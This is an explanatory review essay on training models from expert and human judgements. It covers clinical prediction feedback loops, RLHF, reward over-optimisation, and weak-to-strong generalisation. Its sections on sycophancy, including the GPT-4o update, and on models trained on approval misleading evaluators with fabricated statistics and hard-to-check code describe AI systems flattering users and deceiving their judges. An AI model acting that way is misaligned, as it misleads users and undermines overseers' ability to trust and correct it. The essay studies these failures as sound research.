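A model updated every year did much better than one that was never updated when predictions had no influence on patients, but did worse when that influence was included. Adam and colleagues also found that AUC, a common performance measure, can fail to reflect the damage. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model can raise everyone's predicted risk and flag many more survivors without any change in its AUC. In one simulation, the AUC stayed stable while the false positive rate, the share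 of survivors flagged, kept rising.

The damage was smaller when simulated doctors followed only some of the predictions. Removing every newly flagged patient from the training data also worked well, though the model then gets no new examples of the deaths it predicted. Removing only the flagged patients the model was least sure about worked worse than removing patients at random from all those recorded as having died.

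The same researchers described this problem in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They found that keeping old data helps protect against it. If a developer has 5,000 correctly labeled cases from before deployment and 5,000 newer ones, 10% of which are mislabeled, training on all of them reduces the share of wrong labels to 5%. Simpler models also degraded less when there were many false positives, because they were less able to fit the wrong labels.

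Software that looks for mislabelled examples helped less. On income data, three methods found random errors fairly well but were worse at finding errors the model had created. On credit data, none of them found the model's errors better than chance. This is probably because such errors follow a consistent pattern, so they look much like real examples.

The simulations offer some support for human correction. One model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, but simulated people corrected a random half of these errors. Another used a stricter threshold and wrongly flagged 10%, and nobody corrected its errors. The first model deteriorated less, although both began with about the same number of wrong labels. Random corrections remove some errors that the model was confident about, whereas a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones.

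Real reviewers may not correct errors at random. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested visual cues that mark uncertain predictions for people checking image labels, and it warns that reviewers may stop inspecting unmarked predictions. If they do, the model's confident errors are the most likely to go uncorrected.

These simulations are deliberately extreme, since doctors do reject predictions and many wrongly flagged patients would live. But the effect also occurs outside simulations. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis that found that price estimates on Zillow, a property website, amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices after overestimates.

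### When a correct warning looks like an error

A useful warning can also make the next model less accurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient will die without more intensive care, the doctors provide it, and the patient lives. The record shows dangerous test results but no death, so a model trained on it may underestimate the risk for similar patients. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that replacing a risk score that prompts treatment can leave the new score miscalibrated.

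Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used simulations to estimate the size of the effect in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, which appeared in a journal in 2023. In one experiment, they divided intensive care records into ten periods and retrained a model after each, with its threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. They assumed that doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted. After one retraining, the share of survivors the model left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%. Among 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from 504 to 657.

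The fall is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called low-risk died because staff neglected them. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, the model prevents between four and five deaths and neglect causes about four. The deaths from neglect could worsen the model's performance a lot because they occur among patients who look healthy. To catch 90% of deaths, the model must then flag many more healthy-looking people.

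The researchers tried giving the new model information about which patients doctors had treated differently because of a prediction. They also tried leaving those patients out. Neither method fully restored performance. Using one model can also worsen another's performance. When simulated doctors used a kidney injury model to prevent some injuries, a later model for predicting death raised more false alarms, because preventing those injuries had also prevented some deaths.

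In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions affect. An override log already does part of this.

### Clinicians who accept almost everything

A log of decisions is less useful when the decisions involve little judgement. Singh and colleagues describe an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations and call her acceptances nearly uninformative. Suppose 80% of a model's recommendations are good, and she accepts 96% of the good ones and 91% of the bad ones (95% overall). Her acceptance then raises the chance that a recommendation is good only from 80% to 80.8%. A more careful colleague accepts 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so her acceptance raises the chance to about 93%. About 22 independent acceptances from clinicians like the first would provide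 as much evidence as one from her colleague.

The first clinician's rare rejections are more informative, since each one lowers the chance that the advice is good from 80% to 64%. A developer could keep her rejections and give her acceptances little weight. But a high acceptance rate alone doesn't identify such clinicians, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 95% of the advice from a model that is right 95% of the time. Estimating capability from agreement with the model makes them even harder to identify, since someone who nearly always agrees will look highly capable.

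Planted errors can separate experts' real agreement with a model from deference to it, as in EduPanel and *Bias in the Loop*. Planting errors is risky in a clinic, so the system would have to reveal each one before anyone acted on it. Clinicians who knew about the practice might also trust the model's real advice less.

### Advice the model has stopped giving

Retraining can also remove a recommendation. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 100 of which are to start an SGLT2 inhibitor. Clinicians override 70 of those and 90 of the other 900, an override rate of 16%. If the retrained model stops recommending the drug and nothing else changes, the override rate falls to 10% (90 of 900). The system appears to have improved, but the 30 patients a month who would have started the drug after a recommendation now get it only if a clinician thinks of it herself.

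Clinicians can keep rejecting a bad recommendation until retraining removes it, but overrides can't bring back a good one that the model has wrongly dropped. Nobody can accept or override advice that the model doesn't give, so the log contains no sign of the loss. Singh and colleagues write that suppression bias gradually removed recommendations in their own deployment.

Policing models have a similar problem. Adam and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of a system that sends police to areas in proportion to the crime they discover there. Even if two areas' crime rates differ only slightly, the system eventually sends all the police to one of them. With no police in the other area, it discovers no crimes there that would correct the mistake.

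### Asking the expert first

The most direct way to avoid anchoring is to record the expert's judgement before she sees the model's prediction. If she also records her decision afterwards, the developer can measure the model's influence. For example, if a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees the model's 30% and changes her estimate to 28%, the developer can train on the 20%.

The doctor then has to decide twice. Adam and colleagues think clinics could do this without disrupting their work only for a random fraction of patients. They would use these cases to find where clinicians and the model disagree, and leave unreliable predictions out of retraining.

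*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system that saves some effort. An AI judge and a person label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides the label after seeing both answers and the AI's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of the reviewer's decisions.

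The stronger reviewer never sees cases where the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. If each gets 10% of yes-or-no answers wrong independently, this will happen 1% of the time. It will happen more often if they share a misunderstanding. A developer could send a random sample of agreements for review, at extra cost. The stronger reviewer also sees the AI's reasoning, which can anchor her judgment.

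Helping people check an answer after they have seen it is a weaker substitute. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people researched a language model's claims online, and some of them had guidance from the same model. The paper concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who have seen answers from an AI that is usually right.

### Withholding and restoring advice

A clinic can also withhold the model's advice in randomly chosen cases. This gives the developer decisions that the model didn't influence and, after enough time, outcomes to compare. But some patients miss good advice. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 heart-failure patients and withholds SGLT2 advice for 5% of them, and 30% of those 50 would have started the drug only if advised to. If the drug cuts admissions from 10% to 7.4%, as assumed earlier, withholding the advice would lead to about 0.4 extra admissions on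 average.

Withholding the model's advice for 50 patients is a small drawback, but 50 patients are far too few to measure the drug's effect. Their cases are more useful for showing what clinicians do without advice. If the model warns of something that can kill within hours, withholding even a few warnings may be unacceptable.

Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept randomised predictions, because similar patients might get inconsistent ones and clinicians would lose trust in the model. Withholding advice would at least avoid this inconsistency. Hospitals sometimes run a silent trial before deployment, in which the model makes predictions that nobody sees. This measures the model's initial accuracy, but it can't reveal a feedback loop, because the predictions don't influence anyone.

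After retraining has removed a piece of advice, the system can still show it occasionally, even though the model now gives it a low score. Suppose the advice is to start a drug, 100 patients a month are eligible, and the system has a 5% chance of showing the advice for each one. Clinicians would see it about 60 times a year. If they still overrode it 70% of the time, about 18 patients a year would start the drug.

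Showing clinicians the advice that the retrained model dropped won't help if they refuse it for the same reason as before. The developer would need to support less experienced clinicians, or show the advice to those who can use it, and then track the patients' outcomes. Dropping the advice may also have been correct, so showing it again is safest for treatments that guidelines already recommend.

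### An independent test set

Developers cannot evaluate any of these remedies with labels that the model has influenced. They need a test set drawn at random from all eligible patients, including those for whom the model gave no advice, and labelled by experts who have not seen the model's answers. A test set limited to cases where the model made a recommendation would miss patients who should have received one but did not.

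Such a set is expensive to label and becomes outdated as patients and treatments change. Replacing it with recent reviewed cases would save money but bring the model's influence back into the test. If the model affects treatment, even blind labels don't remove all of its influence, because a patient's test results may already reflect care that an earlier prediction prompted. Experts who label the set can also share a mistaken belief, such as the worry about SGLT2 inhibitors and potassium, whether or not they have seen the model's advice.

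## Do language models overfit to the people who judge them?

Most chatbots learn partly from people who compare or rate their answers, which makes language models the best-studied case of training on judges' opinions. The early results were very good. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text from the internet, into InstructGPT, which did what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked the model's answers, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained GPT-3 to score highly on it.

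The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT, trained with feedback from a small team, to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, the contractors preferred it 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

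Truthfulness mostly improved too. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on a test of common falsehoods.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked for ordinary overfitting. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, so they had learned few of the contractors' personal quirks. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for the models to do better. But testing on new contractors from the same suppliers can't reveal a mistake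 that all the contractors make.

### Training harder against a learned reward

A reward model is an imperfect estimate of what judges would say, so it scores some answers higher than they deserve. The harder a developer trains a language model against it, the more of those answers the language model produces. This leads to reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

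Measuring this overfitting properly takes more true ratings than people could affordably supply, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters acted as the "gold" judge, and whatever it preferred counted as truly better. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a small reward model and used the gold judge to check whether the answers had improved.

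They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, leaves the policy unchanged: it writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the original model's usual behaviour, using the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence. If *d* is this distance, the gold score *R* follows

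$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β. The distance is given by $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so the whole curve can be calculated by hand. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
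|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,000, although the reward model gives the chosen answer a higher score. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions matched the results well in tests with up to 60,000.

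Random noise in the reward model explains part of the gap between measured and true quality. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of an apparent gain is real. But such noise only slows improvement and doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to favour length, and the policy would write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

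Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Collecting new judgements during training should also help. If a developer stops *k* times to collect them and train a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra β*d* log *k*. The researchers calculated this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

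*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) developed a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data and closely fits their experiments.

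The "true" judge in all of this work was a model, first the 6-billion-parameter reward model, then GPT-4, then a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The experiments therefore measure how far a learned reward departs from a judge that is right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. When people do the labelling, they may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and testing whether they do requires experiments with people. If they do, more labels or a bigger reward model would just reproduce those choices more faithfully.

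### Judges who like agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, which they define as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user said she didn't think a correct answer was right, the assistants often apologised and gave a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These assistants are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for the cause of the behaviour, and that work is more relevant today.

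"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 preference pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 described each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so when an answer flatters a mistaken user, the outcome depends on whether the judge notices the mistake.

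Judges often don't notice false answers when the subject is hard. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or agreed with her persuasively. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions, so vanity can't explain their choices. They were choosing between two convincing explanations without the knowledge to tell which was true, like the EduPanel experts who accepted the wrong account of DNA copying.

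Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be its only cause. Still, when choosing from 4,096 answers by a model told to be sycophantic, the reward model picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers.

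The more recent *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the preference data are less to blame than this implies. It re-examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others, and separated cases in which the user's claim was valid from cases in which it wasn't. Preferred answers validated the user slightly more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. Confirming a user's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun, for example, isn't sycophantic. There is pressure to agree in some cases, depending on the subject, how open the user is and how the judges were instructed. The paper also cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships, where there are no agreed correct answers.

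A model trained on doctors' overrides may come to agree with doctors more often because it has learned from them, or only because it has learned to please them. A developer can't tell which from the overall rate of agreement, and so needs to measure separately how often the model agrees with doctors when they are right and when they are wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

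OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, a post on a programmer's blog, criticised the first explanation as thin and welcomed the second, which describes how OpenAI builds and tests its updates. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarises OpenAI's diagnosis that the reward based on thumbs data weakened the influence of the other reward models used in training.

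A language model can overfit to the people who judge it without anyone intending to reward flattery. Suppose the existing reward models score a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it two points above. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the flattering answer still scores lower, because 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25. If they make up half, it scores half a point higher, even though the existing reward models penalize it as much as before.

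OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The company had told testers to focus on tone and style and had not asked them to look for sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their responses with everyone else's. Users liked the new version, and the company released it. The A/B tests had the same weakness as the thumbs data, since both measured whether people were pleased. The testers' unease was the only other kind of evidence, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the test results.

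OpenAI arrived at this explanation after the event, and we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, describes a changed approach, in which OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. In early measurements, sycophantic answers were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures for a model that is no longer new, but they suggest that developers can train against a known weakness in their judges once they can measure it.

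### Evaluators who became worse at spotting errors

Flattery works on people who want to be agreed with. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could also teach models to mislead people who were trying hard to be accurate and earned more when they succeeded.

They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

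The researchers trained the models with three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

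| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In every case, evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

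The trained models' mistakes were harder to see. On a question about open-access journals, the original model gave a loose argument for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with fabricated statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Programs written by trained models were more tangled, so students gave up on reading them and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

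When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and people were misled much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. Training on approval can also make reviewers' later decisions less useful for retraining. After such training, the share of wrong programs that students caught fell from about 70% to 52%. If students also overturned 10% of correct programs, their review would improve the labels only when more than about 16% of programs were wrong, up from about 12% before the training.

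Researchers dispute how far the result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three set-ups, reran the experiment and found no support for the original claim. In a longer post under the same title, they call their own evidence "not comprehensive". They doubt that the original experiments show much about how often standard training produces misleading models, but they don't claim that it produces none.

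The programming reward is an obvious target for this criticism, because it trained the model to pass two easy tests. Wen and colleagues answered that the reward correlated with students' judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as one student's judgements correlated with another's (0.63), so if the tests were easy to fool, the students were too. But two of the three set-ups have not been repeated and one replication failed, so the percentages in the table are weak evidence about chatbots in general. They are better evidence that developers should measure whether reviewers can still catch known errors after each round of training, as well as whether they approve of more answers.

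### Students that outperform their supervisor

In the cases so far, models have learned their judges' errors, but a capable model may also resist some of them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with a weak model in place of a fallible human. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, errors included. The strong model was usually more accurate than the small one.

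This is possible because the strong student model already knows a lot about the task before it sees any labels. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can easily represent, the simplest way to fit most of the labels is to do the task properly. But the student can learn mistakes that do follow such a pattern.

Burns and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

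$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

With the widest difference between the two models, a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, plain training recovered about 25% of the gap on typical language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. The term rewards the student for confident predictions, even if they contradict the label:

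$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(\text{student}, \text{label}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\text{student}, \text{student's own best guess})$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to the target answer. Suppose the supervisor's label is "yes", the student strongly favours "no", and α is 0.75. Plain training would push the student all the way towards "yes". With the extra term, the loss is lowest when the student gives "no" a probability of 75%, so it still disagrees with the supervisor. If the student already favours "yes", both parts of the loss push it towards "yes", as plain training would.

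Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) made the link between disagreement and improvement exact in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For models that predict numbers, and under certain assumptions, they proved that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement between them}$$

with all three measured as average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 25 and the trained student still differs from its labels by 10, the student's error is at most 15. A student that reproduces every label has no guaranteed gain. The main assumption is that the truth is something the student could learn to express. Disagreement alone proves nothing, because a student that couldn't represent the truth might differ from its supervisor by being even more wrong.

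There are good reasons to expect less from human overrides. Plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and a reward model trained on overrides also predicts preferences. The confidence term also protects a student's disagreements whether or not they are right. If a doctor rejects a drug because of something the patient told her, the model may be very confident but lack that information, and the term would help it ignore the doctor's override.

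A weak model's mistakes may also differ from an expert's. GPT-2 makes mistakes because it has learned little, and a model like GPT-4 can often detect that a label makes no sense. Doctors who worry about potassium share a plausible belief that probably appears many times in the strong model's training text. If so, the strong model has little basis for rejecting their labels, and may have learned the same belief before it was trained on them.

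### Training on rejections and corrections

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, is the clearest commercial case of training on accepted and rejected suggestions. Its developers score each suggestion by the user's actual response instead of a reward model's estimate of it, which avoids the gap that Gao and colleagues measured. Responses to an older version's suggestions are a poor guide to the suggestions the model makes now, so the developers release new versions frequently and train on the latest responses.

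What users accept can still differ from what is correct. Users can usually tell at a glance whether a short edit that finishes a line is right, but the students who checked whole programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted almost half of the wrong ones after the model was trained. If the same reward were applied to longer pieces of code, the acceptance rate could rise for the same reason approval rose in that experiment.

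Corrections carry more information than rejections, but few studies have tested what a language model gains from experts' corrections. *SenseAI* (Kabalisa, 2026) presents a dataset built for this purpose. GPT-5 models read news about 40 companies listed on US stock exchanges and rated each item on a five-point scale from bearish (bad for the share price) to bullish (good for it). A postgraduate finance student reviewed all 1,439 ratings and changed 51.4% of them. Nearly all the changes were small, such as from "slightly bullish" to "bullish", and none switched a rating between bearish and bullish.

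Kabalisa's paper leaves training to future work, though it argues that such consistent errors should be easy to train away, and its abstract calls correction data "both necessary and sufficient for targeted improvement". Because one reviewer made all the corrections, a model trained on them could learn where that person draws the line between "slightly bullish" and "bullish" without learning anything about markets. The quality check can't rule this out, because it only compares the reviewer's labels with the same reviewer's later ones. The dataset records each share price four hours after the rating, so it could be used to test whether the corrections predicted prices better than the model did, but that comparison isn't among the paper's six findings.

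A small pilot did measure the effect of training on corrections, though the corrections came from a model. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, took maths problems that two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solved on some attempts but not others. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A frozen copy of the small model, which could also see a worked solution, then continued from the error. The researchers kept the corrections that reached the right answer and made sense on their own, and used them to replace 25%, 50% or 100% of the model's standard training.

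The more corrections the models trained on, the better they predicted corrections to problems they hadn't seen, but they didn't get better at making corrections themselves. When they had to continue from an error without help, models trained on any of the three mixtures did worse than models given standard training. When they started the problems afresh, some mixtures led to slightly better results, but none did so consistently. Training only on corrections also lowered average scores on five sets of competition problems, by 7.25 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger, compared with the same models without this training.

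The pilot could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it had only 25 held-out problems for one model and 20 for the other, and the untrained models already solved about nine in ten of them. Human experts might also write more useful corrections than the small models did. In a separate test, the small models recovered from between 74.5% and 88.5% of errors when they had the worked solution, but flagged at most 25.5% of the faulty attempts when asked whether the working so far was correct. They could reach the right answer without identifying the mistake, so a student may have learned little from their corrections about how to find one. The student still got steadily better at predicting new corrections, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have seen progress throughout.

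## Are outcomes a better training signal than expert judgement?

Training on outcomes should, in principle, avoid the mistakes that experts share. If doctors wrongly believe that a drug is dangerous, the patients who take it will still do well. In Go, this approach produced a program far stronger than any trained on human games. But in medicine and social work, the record of what happened may be late, incomplete or about the wrong thing, and experts' decisions can contain information that the record lacks.

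### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best historical comparison comes from the board game Go, because researchers at Google DeepMind trained programs for it both on expert moves and on game results. The first, AlphaGo, started by copying people. The researchers trained a network on 30 million positions from games on an online server, and it correctly predicted the expert's next move 57.0% of the time on positions it hadn't seen. Silver and colleagues (2016) then had the network play against itself and trained it on who won. They explain that this moved it towards the correct goal of winning games rather than predicting moves. AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion at Go.

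Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. It started with only the rules and improved in a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, using a search that looks ahead through possible moves. A network guides the search.
2. The network trains to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game.
3. The improved network makes the search stronger, so the next round of games is better.

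The network therefore learns from the moves the search chooses as well as from wins and losses. But the search favours moves with a higher estimated chance of winning, so the training doesn't use anyone's opinion of which moves are good.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion. The design had also changed, so this result alone doesn't show that leaving out human games helped. The researchers therefore trained a network of the new design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, so a developer choosing by agreement with experts would have picked it, even though AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

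Google DeepMind (2017) attributes the improvement to no longer being limited by human knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to both games, replacing the handcrafted rules that chess programs traditionally used.

### Does human judgement put a ceiling on performance?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a general argument of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Language models typically learn from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They write that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model can't discover strategies better than those the expert appreciates (quoted in Antonelli's *[Notes] Welcome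 to the Era of Experience* (2025)). Silver repeated the argument in a WIRED interview in April 2026, according to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*.

Suppose professional Go players prefer move A in some position, but playing A wins 50% of games and playing B wins 60%. A model trained on their opinions will choose A, however many professionals the developer asks. A program that plays out both moves needs roughly 390 games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It can play those games quickly, but a doctor can't repeatedly treat the same patient from the same starting point to compare two treatments.

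"Impenetrable" is probably too strong. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, large models outperformed the smaller models whose labels they learned from, and robots trained with RLIF often outperformed the experts who interrupted them. Human data can also be a useful starting point. Silver and Sutton's own example, AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated around a hundred million more and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The argument for outcomes is strongest when experts share a mistaken view and the system can easily test the alternative, as in Go.

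### Training forecasters on prices or results

Forecasting allows a closer comparison because many questions have both signals. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people bet on questions like whether a ceasefire will last until July. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. A developer can train a model to match this price, which is a collective opinion, or wait and train it on the outcome.

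Training on outcomes rewards the right forecast on average, but training on a single outcome can reward a bad one. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For the chance that a fair die lands on six, a forecast of 1/6 has the best average score, about 0.14. But if the die does land on six, that forecast scores 0.69, while a forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0.

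Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this randomness impairs training. He took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small model on them in three ways. One version learned from the correct answers. For the second, he treated each answer as a probability, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of being labelled 100 and a 40% chance of being labelled 0. The third was rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format. After 512 problems, the version trained on correct answers was right about 75% of the time. The version trained on random labels was right about 65% of the time, slightly less often than the version rewarded only for format, at about 67.5%.

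Levy then trained models on real questions. Training on prices from Polymarket's 512 busiest markets reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's cross-entropy from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When he instead trained models on how the questions resolved, they learned to give every question a 50% chance.

The two sets of models answered different questions with different sources of information, so the comparison is weaker evidence for opinion than it appears. The cross-entropy figures measure agreement with the market's prices, so they show that the small model learned to predict the market, but not necessarily events.

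Levy later added that a flaw in his training method weakens the results for outcomes. The method compares several forecasts of the same event and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model tries forecasts of 10% and 0%. If the event doesn't happen, 0% scores better by 0.01. If it does happen, 10% scores better by 0.19. The 10% forecast scores better on average, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But the division makes both differences the same size, so training favours 0%, which scores better nine times out of ten. This would push a model towards overconfidence, so it doesn't obviously explain why Levy's models settled on 50%.

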